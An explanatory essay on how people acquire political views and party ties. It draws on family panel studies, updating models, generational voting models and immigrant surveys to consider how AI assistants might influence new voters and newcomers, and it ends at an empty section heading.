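# How AI assistants may shape the political views of people who have none yet

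## How people come to have political views and party ties

Political socialization is the process by which a person acquires political knowledge, views, habits and loyalties. For example, two people of different ages might be in the middle of this process. The 18-year-old grew up in a home where nobody talked about politics and can vote for the first time this year. The 45-year-old became a citizen last month, after a childhood and half a working life in a country with different parties and political disputes. Each asks an assistant (a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) what the parties stand for.

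Whether an assistant's answer has a lasting effect on a new voter depends on how people form political views. No study appears to have spent several years following new voters who use assistants. Predictions therefore have to rely on theories that political scientists developed to explain the influence of parents, schools, friends and newspapers. Those theories disagree about basic questions, including whether information is what leads people to support a party.

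### What an answer could change

An agent of socialization is a person, group or institution that shapes the process. *Political Socialisation and the Making of Citizens* (Neundorf and Smets, 2016) counts family, peers, schools, the mass media and political events among these agents. Agents teach people about politics and also mobilize them, as when a mother takes her son to the polling station and shows him that people like them vote. Most of this learning is informal, and it continues after 18. Resocialization is the political learning of adults, such as a new citizen aged 45, who have moved to a country with a different political system.

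Party identification is a lasting sense of belonging to a party, not just voting for it once. American survey researchers ask people whether they think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents. They then ask partisans how strong the tie is and independents whether they feel closer to one side. The answers form the seven-point scale described in *Party Identification*, a guide from ICPSR, a social science data archive. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international survey project, instead asks, "Do you usually think of yourself as close to any particular party?" Huddy and Bankert (2017), in *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity*, object that the American question cannot distinguish a felt identity from a considered preference.

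An unattached person identifies with no party and has few settled political views. An independent with many settled political views is not unattached in this sense, and an independent who, when pressed, always feels closer to the same party is a borderline case.

If an 18-year-old learns from an AI assistant that one party wants to raise the minimum wage, she has gained knowledge. If she comes to think the minimum wage should rise, she has formed an issue opinion. She may then vote for the party, which is vote choice, and some years later she may think of it as her party, which is party identification. Any of these can happen without the next. The order can also be reversed, since people who already feel they belong to a party often adopt its positions.

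A single survey question can mix beliefs with preferences. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) distinguish beliefs, which are estimates of how the world is, from preferences, which are likes and dislikes. They note that asking which party manages the economy best draws on both. Two voters can agree on every economic figure and still answer differently because one cares about unemployment and the other about interest rates.

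In practice, too, people's political views and party ties do not always match. According to the book chapter *From Rational Choice to Partisan Identity*, white southerners in the United States who opposed civil rights legislation remained loyal to the Democrats for almost three decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though the party no longer shared their view on the issue. In *Partisanship by Invitation*, McCann and Nishikawa Chávez (2016) tested political advertisements on Mexican immigrants. Advertising for John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, sharply raised their ratings of him, but they remained reluctant to call themselves Republicans. An experiment in which a chatbot changes opinions on a policy therefore does not show that anyone acquired a party tie.

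### Belonging, or a judgement

The older account treats party identification as membership of a group. It goes back to *The American Voter* (1960), which Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes wrote from surveys around the 1952 and 1956 elections. The book's lasting claims, according to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, include that party identification is important and that the average voter was surprisingly unsophisticated. If most people know little about policy, policy is unlikely to be what ties them to a party for decades. Campbell and colleagues called the tie a psychological attachment, and thought it raised a "perceptual screen" through which partisans see mostly what favours their side.

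Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler, in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), added a theory of how such a tie begins. People have pictures of the sort of person who supports each party, such as churchgoers, gun owners or vegetarians. They compare themselves with these pictures and ask, in a line quoted in *The Group Theory of Parties*, "Which assemblage of groups (if any) best describes me?" For an unattached person, the important words are "if any". She may see herself in none of the pictures, or she may know very well which groups she belongs to but have no idea where they sit politically. McCann and Nishikawa Chávez describe many immigrants as being in this second situation. They have a firm sense of themselves as newcomers and firm views on deportation or workplace exploitation, but neither is clearly linked to an American party.

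How strongly people feel they belong to a party varies by country. Huddy and Bankert report surveys that asked partisans whether they say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about their party. In the Netherlands and Sweden, 80% and 65% said they never do, while only 25% of British respondents strongly disagreed that they do. Explanations of party loyalty based on Americans may therefore not apply well in other countries.

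The rival account treats party identification as a judgement that voters keep revising with experience. It began with Anthony Downs (1957), who argued that voters compare what the parties offer with what they want. Achen and Bartels (2006), in *It Feels Like We're Thinking*, question this familiar picture of a voter weighing the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. Morris Fiorina (1981) turned Downs's comparison into a running tally of how the parties have performed. Achen (2002), in *Parental Socialization and Rational Party Identification*, defined the tally precisely. He assumes that the benefits a voter receives from each party vary around a constant average, and he defines identification with a party as the voter's current estimate of how much better that party will treat her in future.

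A new voter has no experience of the parties to average, so in Achen's model she relies on her parents' experience. This is sensible because she will probably end up with a similar income, religion and status, and so the parties will probably treat her similarly. Her initial estimate is ρ × λ × her parents' average experience, where ρ is the correlation between what the parties deliver to parents and what they deliver to children, and λ measures how reliable the parents' experience is. Both lie between 0 and 1. If, for illustration, ρ is 0.7 and λ is 0.8, the parents' own estimate is 0.8 times their average experience and the daughter's is 0.56 times it. She starts out favoring the same party as her parents, but less strongly and with less certainty.

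If λ falls towards zero, so does her starting point. Achen uses this to explain why few people in Germany, France and Italy had party ties in the decades after 1945, because dictatorship had left their parents with little political experience that their children could use. Growing up in a home without political talk, or with parents whose political experience comes from another country, plausibly has the same effect, though Achen does not discuss immigrants.

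Achen deliberately leaves feelings out of the model and concedes that it describes individuals rather poorly, though it has succeeded with averages. It may work anyway partly because voters can take advice from others. A person who knows only enough to listen to people with interests like hers can reach the same conclusion she would have reached by careful calculation. An assistant is an unusual adviser by this standard because it has no income, religion or neighbourhood from which a new voter could judge whether its experience resembles hers.

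Critics of the judgement account usually begin with the stability of party identification. *From Rational Choice to Partisan Identity* cites American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, in which party identification was as stable in the 1970s, through Watergate, as in the 1950s, while opinions on issues changed much more. This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a voter with forty years of evidence should hardly budge after one scandal, whichever account is right. Gerber and Green describe a sharper test. If a Democrat and a Republican are equally uncertain, trust a source equally and update without bias, the same news will move both in the same direction by about the same amount.

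Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, concluded that party loyalty colours perceptions even of supposedly objective events. Gerber and Green had earlier judged that most studies claiming to show such bias were either inconclusive or compatible with unbiased learning. Huddy and Bankert think partisanship is probably a mixture of informed judgement and a sense of belonging, with belonging more prominent when an election is near. Much of this dispute does not apply to people without a party, because they have no party loyalty to colour their perceptions. For them, the remaining question is whether being informed ever leads to a sense of belonging.

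### Childhood, youth or first exposure

Researchers also disagree about when political views and party ties form. On the persistence view, what people absorb before adulthood lasts. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) quotes a statement of this view that describes the residues of early socialization as "relatively immune to change in later years." On the impressionable-years view, people's politics are most easily shaped in late adolescence and early adulthood. On the exposure account, party ties grow with experience of a party system, not with age itself.

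Researchers have not agreed on when the impressionable years begin and end. Neundorf and Smets give 17 to 25 as the traditional range, but also cite one estimate that events have the greatest impact at 18 and 19, and another that runs from 14 to 24 with two separate peaks. Bartels and Jackman (2013), in *A Generational Model of Political Learning*, put the peak between 7 and 17, before adulthood. Bacovsky and Fitzgerald (2023), in *Raising a Politically Engaged Generation*, were still testing whether young people are most open to influence in childhood or adolescence.

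Bartels and Jackman distinguish two meanings of the claim that young people change more easily. The first is that people's views are a running tally that averages the events of their lives equally. An event then moves a 40-year-old half as far as a 20-year-old, only because the older person has twice as many years to average it with. By the time that person is 60, what happened at 20 and what happened at 40 count equally, so events in youth have no special lasting effect. The second, stronger claim is that events in youth permanently carry extra weight. Evidence that young people are changeable fits both claims, so it doesn't show which is correct.

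If the strong version of the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, the 18-year-old is much more open to an assistant's influence than the 45-year-old. If the exposure account is right, they are about equally open, since both are new to the parties. The persistence view implies that the 45-year-old has brought a political outlook along, and that growing up in a home where politics was not discussed has already partly shaped the 18-year-old. Surveys of immigrants matter so much to this argument because age and exposure rise together among people who stay in one country, so researchers can separate their effects only by studying people who arrive as adults.

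### The updating account in numbers

Gerber and Green write the updating account as a formula, using the example of a voter who wants to know whether a politician is honest. The voter has a prior view and some degree of confidence in it. News arrives, and each item counts according to its precision, which is one divided by its variance: high for a thorough and credible investigation, low for a rumour. Then:

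new view = (prior precision × prior view + sum of signal precisions × signals) / total precision

Each signal is multiplied by its precision before being added, and the total precision is the prior precision plus the precisions of all the signals.

A person's view of a party can be placed on a scale from -1 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable). A newcomer starts at 0 with a precision of 0.5, meaning almost no confidence in that view. A settled voter also starts at 0, but years of mixed experience give that view a precision of 20. Both receive ten mildly favourable signals of +0.3, each with precision 1. The newcomer's view moves to 3 / 10.5, or about 0.29, while the settled voter's moves to 3 / 30, or 0.10. Later, forty signals of -0.3 arrive from campaigns, colleagues and governments.

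| | Start | After ten signals of +0.3 | After forty more of -0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (prior precision 0.5) | 0 | 0.29 | -0.18 |
| Settled voter (prior precision 20) | 0 | 0.10 | -0.13 |

The newcomer moves nearly three times as far at first, mostly because of the first signal, which takes the newcomer to 0.20. The other nine together add less than 0.09. Later evidence then cancels this movement and pushes the newcomer the other way. In this model, a few early signals have a large influence, but it does not last against a larger body of contrary experience. The order of the signals does not affect where anyone ends up.

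The formula represents trust as precision, so one answer that a newcomer treats as ten times as precise as an ordinary signal has the same effect as ten ordinary signals. The formula also assumes that errors scatter around the truth and are independent. Ten answers from one assistant may not be independent. If they share a slant, a user who counts them separately will drift towards that slant and grow more confident in it.

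In an experiment reported in *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill found that when people revised their beliefs about political facts, they moved about 73% as far as Bayes' rule requires, with a modest bias towards what they already thought. Because the experiment tested beliefs about facts, the finding may not apply to party ties.

### What could hold a first impression in place

The reversal in the table depends on the newcomer taking in the later signals. Gerber and Green model partisan bias by letting supporters see bad news about their party at a fraction of its strength. If the newcomer has become a supporter after the first ten signals and reads the next forty at half strength, the final view is about -0.06 instead of -0.18. If the newcomer reads all forty as neutral, the final view is still only 0.06, because neutral news dilutes the early good news. To stay at 0.29, the newcomer has to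 avoid the forty signals altogether, which is an extreme form of selective exposure. In the reviews they consulted, from 1969 to 1986, Gerber and Green found little support for the idea that people seek or avoid political information according to what they expect it to contain. Those reviews predate the web, so they are weak evidence about how people choose sources now.

Habit may also play a part. Neundorf and Smets describe evidence that people who vote early in adult life tend to keep voting. Voting may change how they see themselves, and it may be easier the second time because they already know how it works. Researchers have not agreed on the cause, and it is unclear whether other political behaviour is habitual in the same way. Neundorf and Smets also compare the mind to a bookshelf of fixed length, which experiences fill during childhood and youth. Once it is full, new books pile up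 on the floor, so the order in which experiences arrive matters a great deal.

Identity would tie people to a party most strongly. *From Rational Choice to Partisan Identity* describes a loop in which young people identify with a party before they have worked out their convictions, adopt its positions, and feel closer to it as a result. A small early push toward a party could then grow over time instead of fading as it does in the formula.

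But the group-belonging account implies that this push is harder to give. If people become loyal to a party by recognizing themselves among its supporters, an accurate list of policies may teach the 18-year-old a good deal, and perhaps change an opinion or her vote, without attaching her to any party. On this account, the most influential sentences in an assistant's answer would be those describing who supports each party, because she compares herself with the people described. Even these may have little effect until she meets some of those people and finds that she gets on with them.

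## What long-term studies of families and generations found

Parents are the first party supporters most people get to know well. In the spring of 1965 the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a national sample of American high-school seniors and, separately, their parents, to see how much of their parents' politics the teenagers had taken on by the time they were about to leave home. M. Kent Jennings, who started the study, returned to the same families in 1973, 1982 and 1997. By 1997 the seniors were about 50, and the researchers could question their children too.

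### Parents and children in 1965

Jennings and Niemi (1966) reported the first results in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*. The sample had 1,669 seniors from 97 schools, and interviewers reached at least one parent of 94% of them. They chose the mother or the father at random, except for a random third of the students, for whom they tried to interview both. Asking the parents directly was an improvement, since earlier researchers had relied heavily on recollection and inference. But the design missed the roughly 26% of the age group who had already dropped out of school, and so probably missed many homes where nobody discussed politics.

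When Jennings and Niemi sorted students and their parents into Democrats, Independents and Republicans, 59% of the students were in the same group as their parent, and only about 7% were in the opposing party. Some of that agreement was due to chance, since about 35% of the pairs would have matched with the same totals in each generation and no connection between parent and child.

Parents and children agreed less on other subjects. The figures below are tau-b, a rank correlation that is 1 when parents' and children's answers line up perfectly and 0 when a parent's answer does not help predict the child's.

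| Subject | Parent-child agreement (tau-b) |
|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.47 |
| Federal government's role in integrating schools | 0.34 |
| Prayers in schools | 0.29 |
| Feelings toward Catholics (highest of eight groups) | 0.28 |
| Letting an elected Communist take office | 0.13 |
| Cynicism about national government | 0.12 |
| Feelings toward big business (lowest of eight groups) | 0.08 |
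| Allowing speeches against churches and religion | 0.05 |

Jennings and Niemi thought that parents pass on what is concrete and comes up often. School integration was in the news and in the neighbourhood. The free-speech rights of atheists rarely came up at home, and many parents probably had no firm view to pass on. The students were much more trusting of government than their parents were, whatever the parents felt, and the researchers gave the schools most of the credit. This is surprising, because cynicism sounds like a basic outlook that a child would absorb at home.

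Rebellion explains little of the disagreement. Only 38% of the students reported any important disagreement with their parents, and fewer than 15% of those said it concerned politics or society. A more likely reason is that parent and child had never noticed they disagreed.

Even in 1965, parents passed on their party loyalty much more reliably than their political opinions. A teenager could leave home a Democrat and have few settled views about what the party should do.

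### Children whose parents gave no lead

Jennings and Niemi argued that parents who give few cues leave "ambiguous or empty psychological spaces" for others to fill. Their results for Independent parents who leaned toward neither party, about one parent in ten, give a rough idea of what happened in such cases. Only 28% of these parents' children were Independents of the same kind. Another 29% leaned toward a party, and 43% already identified with one, with Democrats outnumbering Republicans by about two to one. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, had won the presidency in a landslide a few months earlier, and the researchers suspected that Democratic majorities in the country, or the political mood at school, were drawing students toward the Democrats.

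Independent parents are an imperfect substitute for parents who don't talk about politics, since some Independents discuss it often. A better test is to compare political homes with unpolitical ones, as Jennings and Niemi did in 1966. They expected parents in political homes to pass on more of their political views, but rejected the idea after examining their data.

Using later waves of the study, Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) found in *Politics across Generations* that children were more likely to take on their parents' politics if the family was highly political and the parents gave consistent cues over time. The first wave may have missed this effect because the researchers had interviewed the parents only once and could not tell lasting party loyalties from temporary ones. They also found that people who took on their parents' politics early had steadier views as adults.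 Children from unpolitical homes, who are the closest match in this panel to politically unattached people, take on less of their parents' politics and enter adulthood with more of their views unsettled.

Elias Dinas (2014) complicated this in *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?* Using the same panel, he found that the children most likely to adopt their parents' views were also the most likely to abandon them later. Politically engaged parents raise children who follow politics, and those children then meet people, issues and events that test what they learned at home. Both findings bear on how open a child from an unpolitical home is to new views. She has less to give up, so she resists new arguments less, but she also pays less attention to politics, so she hears fewer of them.

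### What children think their parents think

All these figures compare the parent's answer with the child's. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, point out that a match does not prove that the parent passed their party on to the child. For example, a son might become a Republican because he wrongly believes that his Republican parents are Democrats and wants to annoy them. They therefore divide transmission into two steps, in which the child must first perceive the parent's party correctly and then adopt it.

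They tested this on two American surveys that asked children what party their parents supported and also asked the parents themselves. One dates from 1988 and the other from 2006 and 2008. In the later survey, which compared children with their mothers, the results were:

| | Child perceives mother's party correctly | Child perceives it incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the party she is thought to have | 48.8% | 20.2% |
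| Rejects it | 18.0% | 13.0% |

Fewer than half of the children both knew their mother's party and shared it. The 1988 figures were similar, at about 46% for each parent. *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (Hatemi and Ojeda, 2020) repeated the analysis with three studies and 4,852 parent-child pairs and again found a transmission rate below half.

Ojeda and Hatemi's table supports much of the older view, although they present their findings as overturning it. Among children who knew their mother's party, 73% shared it, and among those who had it wrong, 61% followed the party they thought she had. Most children in this survey therefore sided with the party they believed was their mother's, and a large part of the failure to share her actual party came from the third who were mistaken about it.

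Even that reading may overstate parents' influence. The child reported both her own party and her guess about her mother's. A Democrat who has never discussed politics with her mother may assume that her mother is a Democrat too. The table would then count her as following her mother when she had only assumed they agreed. Both surveys also included adult children, some of whom may have shared a parent's party at 18 and dropped it later.

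The two steps help explain why political homes matter. Hatemi and Ojeda found that a political household made children better at recognizing their parents' party but no more inclined to adopt it. In a corrected table published later (Hatemi and Ojeda 2022), the parent's actual party predicted the child's guess more strongly in political households, in both of the data sets where they could run this test. Closeness to the parent, and how strongly the parent held their views, made children want to be like their parents but no better at telling what their parents thought. Education seemed to make children more likely to reject whatever party they believed their parents had.

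### Party hostility at eleven

The 1965 students grew up in a period when children could support one party without disliking the other. In *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents*, Tyler and Iyengar (2022) tested whether this was still true. They compared a 1980 telephone survey of Wisconsin families with children aged 10 to 17 and a 2019 online survey of U.S. families with children aged 11 to 17. In both surveys, parents and children rated how often they could trust each party to do what is right, on a scale from 1 to 5.

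In 1980, adolescents who identified with a party rated their trust in the opposing party at 3.14 on average, slightly above "about half of the time." In 2019 the average was 2.01, or "not very often." Adolescents trusted the opposing party more than adults did by 0.39 points in 1980, but by only 0.11 points in 2019. Eleven-year-olds in 2019 were already about as distrustful as seventeen-year-olds.

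Parents and children had also become more alike. Among children of Democrats and Republicans, 56% shared their parent's party in 1980 and around 81% did in 2019. The figure from the 1965 interviews is about 61%, but the comparison is loose because Jennings and Niemi counted people who only leaned toward a party as Independents. Children's trust in the parties also came to follow their parents' more closely. For each extra point of difference between a parent's trust in the two parties, the difference in the child's trust was 0.23 points wider in 1980 and 0.74 points wider in 2019. In 2019, the adolescents who had not adopted their parent's party were the least hostile.

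It is hard to say how much of this is change over time, because one survey covers a single Midwestern state by telephone and the other the whole country through a commercial internet panel. Parents who join such a panel may be more political than average, and a child answering at home may have a parent nearby. Still, a drop of more than a full point on a five-point scale seems too large to be explained by method alone, and it is consistent with national surveys of adults. Many young people in the United States identify with one party and dislike the other years before they can vote. Eighteen-year-olds with no party are less common than the textbooks of the 1960s suggest, and those who later choose one will find that their friends have strong feelings about the other.

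### The weight of events at different ages

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the impressionable-years view against a rival hypothesis that people become steadily more resistant to change throughout life. They used American election studies that had interviewed the same people more than once, from 1956 to 1960, from 1972 to 1976, and in 1980.

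A person can give different answers in two interviews without having changed her mind. She may have misread the question, or had no opinion and picked an answer at random. If young people do this more often, their views will seem to change more than they really do. Krosnick and Alwin used a statistical model that estimates this inconsistency separately from real change. After accounting for it, they still found that young adults' views were the least stable. Stability rose sharply just after early adulthood and then stayed high, which fits the impressionable-years hypothesis rather than a slow, lifelong hardening. Later studies found that views become somewhat less stable again in old age, and that people in middle adulthood are the hardest to persuade.

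Young adults might change their political views more simply because more happens to them. They leave home, start work and meet new people, and a 45-year-old who did all that in one year might change as well. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this problem by using Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, to compare people of different ages with the same exposure to an event. The results supported the impressionable-years view, so young people appear to give new information more weight.

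Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated how much more. Their model treats a generation's leaning as a sum of impressions. For every year that a voter has lived through, it takes the president's approval rating as a measure of how well things were going for the president's party, multiplies this by a weight that depends on the voter's age at the time, and adds the result to the total:

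leaning = sum over all years of (weight at that age × impression left by that year)

The researchers estimated the weights from the voting record rather than setting them in advance, and the largest were for the teenage and early adult years.

To illustrate the weights with invented numbers, suppose a year has a weight of 3 for anyone aged 14 to 24 and 1 for anyone older. An unpopular Republican president serves four years, and each year leaves an impression of -0.1, with negative numbers favouring the Democrats. A voter aged 18 to 21 in those years moves by 4 × 3 × -0.1, or -1.2, while a voter aged 40 to 43 moves by -0.4. Two decades later a popular Republican serves four years, at +0.1 a year, and both voters gain 0.4. The older voter is back at zero, but the younger one is still at -0.8 and would need eight more such years to reach zero. This illustrates Bartels and Jackman's stronger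 claim about youth, that early events permanently carry extra weight.

The fitted model explains more than 80% of the variation in American voting trends over half a century. That is impressive for so simple a model, but it describes whole groups of voters and does not predict how a particular 18-year-old will vote. A presidency is also a much bigger event than one conversation with a person or an AI assistant, because it brings four or eight years of daily news that everybody she knows is reacting to as well.

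Fisher (2025) finds that Americans born since 1973 began their adult lives voting considerably more Democratic than older generations, a difference that stands out even compared with other demographic differences. The impressionable-years hypothesis predicts that they will keep voting this way, but this can't be confirmed until they are older.

### Genes, neighbourhoods and birth years

A parent and child who both vote Republican may also share a neighbourhood, a church, an income and half their genes. Jennings and Niemi warned at the outset that a high correlation between parent and child is therefore only a first reason to suspect influence. They considered a low correlation fairly good evidence that little is being passed on. By that standard, the most secure finding from 1965 is that parents had little influence on their children's cynicism or views on free speech. The finding about party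 needs more support, and the 2009 analysis provided some. The link between parent and child held up under an extensive set of statistical controls, although such controls can't fully account for a shared neighbourhood.

Genes are even harder to rule out in a survey of ordinary families. Researchers usually estimate their influence by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half as much of the DNA that varies between people. *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes* (2009) reports that family and other shared surroundings matter in adolescence, and that a sizeable genetic influence appears in the early 20s among people who have left home and then remains stable through adulthood. So if a 30-year-old woman thinks like her father, his conversation may have influenced her less than the correlation between parents' and children's views suggests.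 This objection applies more to political attitudes than to party choice. *Is There a "Party" in Your Genes?*, by Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009), found little if any genetic influence on which party Americans identified with, though genes did seem to affect how strongly they felt about it.

Research on generations has difficulty separating the effects of age, generation and the times, because a person's birth year is the current year minus her age, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. A survey that compares 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds today compares two generations as well as two ages. Following the 20-year-olds for forty years keeps the generation the same, but the times change as they age. Comparing today's 20-year-olds with those of 1985 keeps the age the same but changes both the times and the generation. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions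 to separate the effects. Ghitza and colleagues assume that generations differ because of the events they lived through, that presidential approval measures those events well enough, and that age shapes the weights in the same way for everyone.

The last two assumptions may be weakening. An earlier forecast, *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election* (Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman, 2020), said that its results raised new questions about comparing generations in a time of extreme polarization. If most people approve of their own party's president whatever happens, approval ratings no longer reflect events very well. If children already dislike the other party at eleven, the formative years may now come earlier.

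These studies are a poor guide to how a new citizen aged 45 forms political views, because almost everyone that age in the American panels had lived with the same two parties since birth.

### Where an assistant might find an opening

The findings on parents suggest that an assistant has the most room to influence children whose parents have said little about politics. In 1965, the children of parents with no party soon took sides, disproportionately with the party that had just won. Today an assistant could be one of the influences on such a child, along with school, friends and the news.

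An assistant probably could not matter as much as a parent, and a comparison from the 1965 interviews helps explain why. In those interviews, 74% of students shared their parent's religious denomination, about 15 percentage points more than shared the parent's party. Jennings and Niemi attribute this difference partly to practice. A child usually attends the same church throughout childhood, often and with her family, and few people try to talk her into another one. Politics comes up mainly around elections, and she cannot vote. Smith and Wang (2025), who study party affiliation within Florida households, also write that daily interactions at home often form political identities. In terms of the updating formula, a single answer from an assistant is one signal, while a parent sends signals for eighteen years.

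Frequent churchgoing had less effect on belief. Parents' and students' views on whether the Bible is literally true correlated at only 0.30, about the same as their views on school prayer. Repeated attendance seems to have given children a community more than a doctrine. An assistant is in nearly the reverse position, since it can explain a party's doctrine at any hour but can't offer a community to join.

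Trust is a parent's other advantage. If Hatemi and Ojeda are right, children learn their parents' views from political talk and want to share them because they feel close to their parents. An assistant can easily talk about politics. A teenager who consults it every day about homework, friends and her health may come to trust it as well, and its political answers would then influence her more than a stranger's leaflet would. A single answer to someone who first opened the application that morning has neither advantage.

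An assistant might strengthen parents' influence. About a third of the children in Ojeda and Hatemi's later survey were wrong about their mother's party, and some of them probably didn't know enough about the parties to connect what she said at home with one of them. A girl who learns from an assistant which party wants to cut business taxes may understand what her mother has been complaining about for years. She can then knowingly agree or disagree with her mother.

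## What surveys of immigrants and their children found

Studying immigrants lets researchers separate age from experience of a party system. A 45-year-old who moved to Ohio from Seoul two years ago is the same age as many of her neighbours but has seen almost none of the campaigns they have. If the exposure account is right, she should be about as likely to identify with an American party as a 25-year-old who arrived at the same time.

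### Years of age and years of residence

Wong (2000), in *The Effects of Age and Political Exposure on the Development of Party Identification*, tested this with two American surveys. For the Los Angeles Survey of Urban Inequality, in 1993 and 1994, interviewers questioned adults across the county in English, Spanish, Korean, Mandarin or Cantonese. For the Latino National Political Survey, in 1989 and 1990, they questioned people of Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban origin in English or Spanish. Interviews in English alone would miss many of the newcomers who know least about the parties.

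Wong kept only the respondents who had moved to the United States. She counted those who thought of themselves as Democrats or Republicans as having a party, counted those who gave no preference or didn't know as having none, and left out Independents. She then fitted the same logistic model to each group:

log(odds of having a party) = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × years in the US + b₃ × education + b₄ × income

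The odds are the chance of having a party divided by the chance of having none. Each coefficient is the change in the log of the odds when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, so ten more years in the country multiply the odds by e^(10 × b₂).

| Group | Per year of residence (b₂) | Per year of age (b₁) | Ten years of residence multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, Los Angeles | 0.064 | -0.007 | 1.9 |
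| Latino, Los Angeles | 0.045 | -0.007 | 1.6 |
| Mexican, Latino survey | 0.023 | 0.010 | 1.3 |
| Puerto Rican, Latino survey | 0.050 | 0.020 | 1.6 |
| Cuban, Latino survey | 0.030 | 0.045 | 1.3 |

For a newcomer with a 30% chance of identifying with a party, ten more years of residence raise that chance to about 45% at the rate for Asian immigrants in Los Angeles, and to about 40% at the rate for Latino immigrants there. Being ten years older, with the same length of residence, multiplies the odds by 0.93 in both groups, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Two immigrants who had each spent ten years in Los Angeles, one aged 28 and the other 58, were about equally likely to identify with a party.

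Wong's finding counts against the idea that people come to identify with a party only while they are young. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the impressionable-years view, because Wong measured whether people identified with a party, not how easily someone could have steered them toward a particular one.

The argument depends mostly on the Los Angeles results. Among Mexican immigrants, the estimates for age and residence are so close and so uncertain that the difference between them could be due to chance. The Puerto Rican estimates are only slightly clearer.

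Cubans are the exception. Among them, age clearly predicted having a party, but length of residence did not. Wong suggests that many Cubans settled in places like Dade County, Florida, where Spanish-speaking Cuban officials were already mobilizing and teaching voters, so newcomers needed less time and less English to acquire a party. The exception may be smaller than it looks, because the Cuban coefficient for length of residence is larger than the Mexican one, though less precise. Wong's figures also imply that a typical Cuban respondent had a nearly 90% or higher chance of naming a party, so the sample had few Cubans without a party to compare with the rest.

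Earlier research on people who had just won the vote reached the opposite conclusion. Richard Niemi and colleagues studied new electorates in three countries, including Swiss women, who could not vote in national elections until 1971. They found that party ties grew with age, not with firsthand experience of elections. But a Swiss woman of 50 had heard about the Swiss parties all her life, and the researchers conceded that people without a vote may pick up political information and feelings at home. Immigrants come closer to starting with no knowledge of their new country's parties or feelings about them.

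### Citizenship, English and newspapers

Years of residence affect immigrants only through what happens during them, so Wong added possible explanations to the model one at a time. If long-settled immigrants identify with a party because they have become citizens, for example, the coefficient for residence should shrink once the model includes citizenship.

The link between length of residence and party ties weakened once citizenship was taken into account, from 0.064 to 0.037 for Asian immigrants in Los Angeles and from 0.045 to 0.034 for Latino immigrants there. Among Mexicans in the Latino survey it fell from 0.023 to 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Preparing for the citizenship test may teach people about the parties, and gaining the vote gives them a reason to care. But people who already follow politics may also be quicker to apply, as Wong acknowledges. Formal citizenship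 can't be the whole explanation, because Puerto Ricans are US citizens before they move to the mainland and their party ties still grew with residence.

In Los Angeles, immigrants who spoke English well were also more likely to identify with a political party. Controlling for English ability cut the residence coefficient by about a quarter for Asian immigrants and about two-fifths for Latino immigrants. The Latino survey instead asked which language people usually spoke, and there usually speaking English made no clear difference. Being able to follow politics in English seems to help people develop a party identity, even if they still speak Spanish at home.

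The newspaper results are the most relevant to assistants. Interviewers asked people how many days in the past week they had read about politics in a daily newspaper. Each extra day multiplied the odds of having a party by about 1.1 among Mexicans and 1.4 among Puerto Ricans, with no clear effect among Cubans. But reading did not explain why immigrants who had been in the country for decades were more likely to have a party than recent arrivals, since they read only slightly more political news. When Wong controlled for reading, the residence coefficient went from 0.023 to 0.025 for Mexicans and from 0.050 to 0.042 for Puerto Ricans.

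Wong's data don't show what else immigrants gained from more years in the country. This could include the influence of coworkers and neighbours, repeated campaigns and the experience of living under several governments, none of which a newspaper replaces. Interest in politics may also lead people both to read the news and to choose a party, in which case even the direct link between reading and party ties is weaker than it appears.

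### Views that travel with the migrant

According to the exposure account, immigrants' political views depend on their exposure to the new country. *The Political Resocialization of Immigrants* (White, Nevitte and colleagues, 2008) uses surveys from Canada to compare this account with two others that focus on what immigrants bring with them.

The resistance account extends the persistence view to migrants. It holds that the longer someone has lived in her country of origin, the harder it should be for her to adapt. According to the transfer account, those years help, because someone who followed politics in Manila can apply the habit in Toronto even before she can tell the parties apart. Older immigrants should then be more engaged than younger ones, however recently they arrived. An earlier Canadian study of people who had arrived within the past five years found roughly this.

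White and colleagues found support for both exposure and transfer, and little sign of resistance. The results varied with the attitude or behaviour studied and with the kind of political system people had left. So the 45-year-old new citizen brings political experience with her, and it is more likely to help her learn than to stop her. It may also give her opinions to start from, since White and colleagues cite evidence that migrants can carry over an ideological outlook and even a sense of belonging to a party in their home country.

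People's past concerns can influence which party they come to support. *The Acquisition of Partisanship by Latinos and Asian Americans* (Cain, Kiewiet and Uhlaner, 1991) analysed a survey of Californians from late 1984. The longer Latino immigrants had been in the country, the more likely they were to be Democrats and to identify strongly with the party. Immigrants from China, Korea and Southeast Asia became more Republican with time, which the researchers had expected because of those groups' concerns about foreign policy. Other Asian immigrants did not move toward either party.

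That pattern did not last. *Social Exclusion and Political Identity* (Kuo, Malhotra and Mo, 2017) cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 51% of Asian Americans identified with the Democrats and 27% with the Republicans. Living in a country longer seems to make people more likely to identify with a party, while the party they choose depends on what they care about and what the parties offer at the time. A rule of thumb about which party a group "naturally" supports can go out of date within a generation, and an assistant that had learned it from older texts would mislead people.

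### Why many stay without a party

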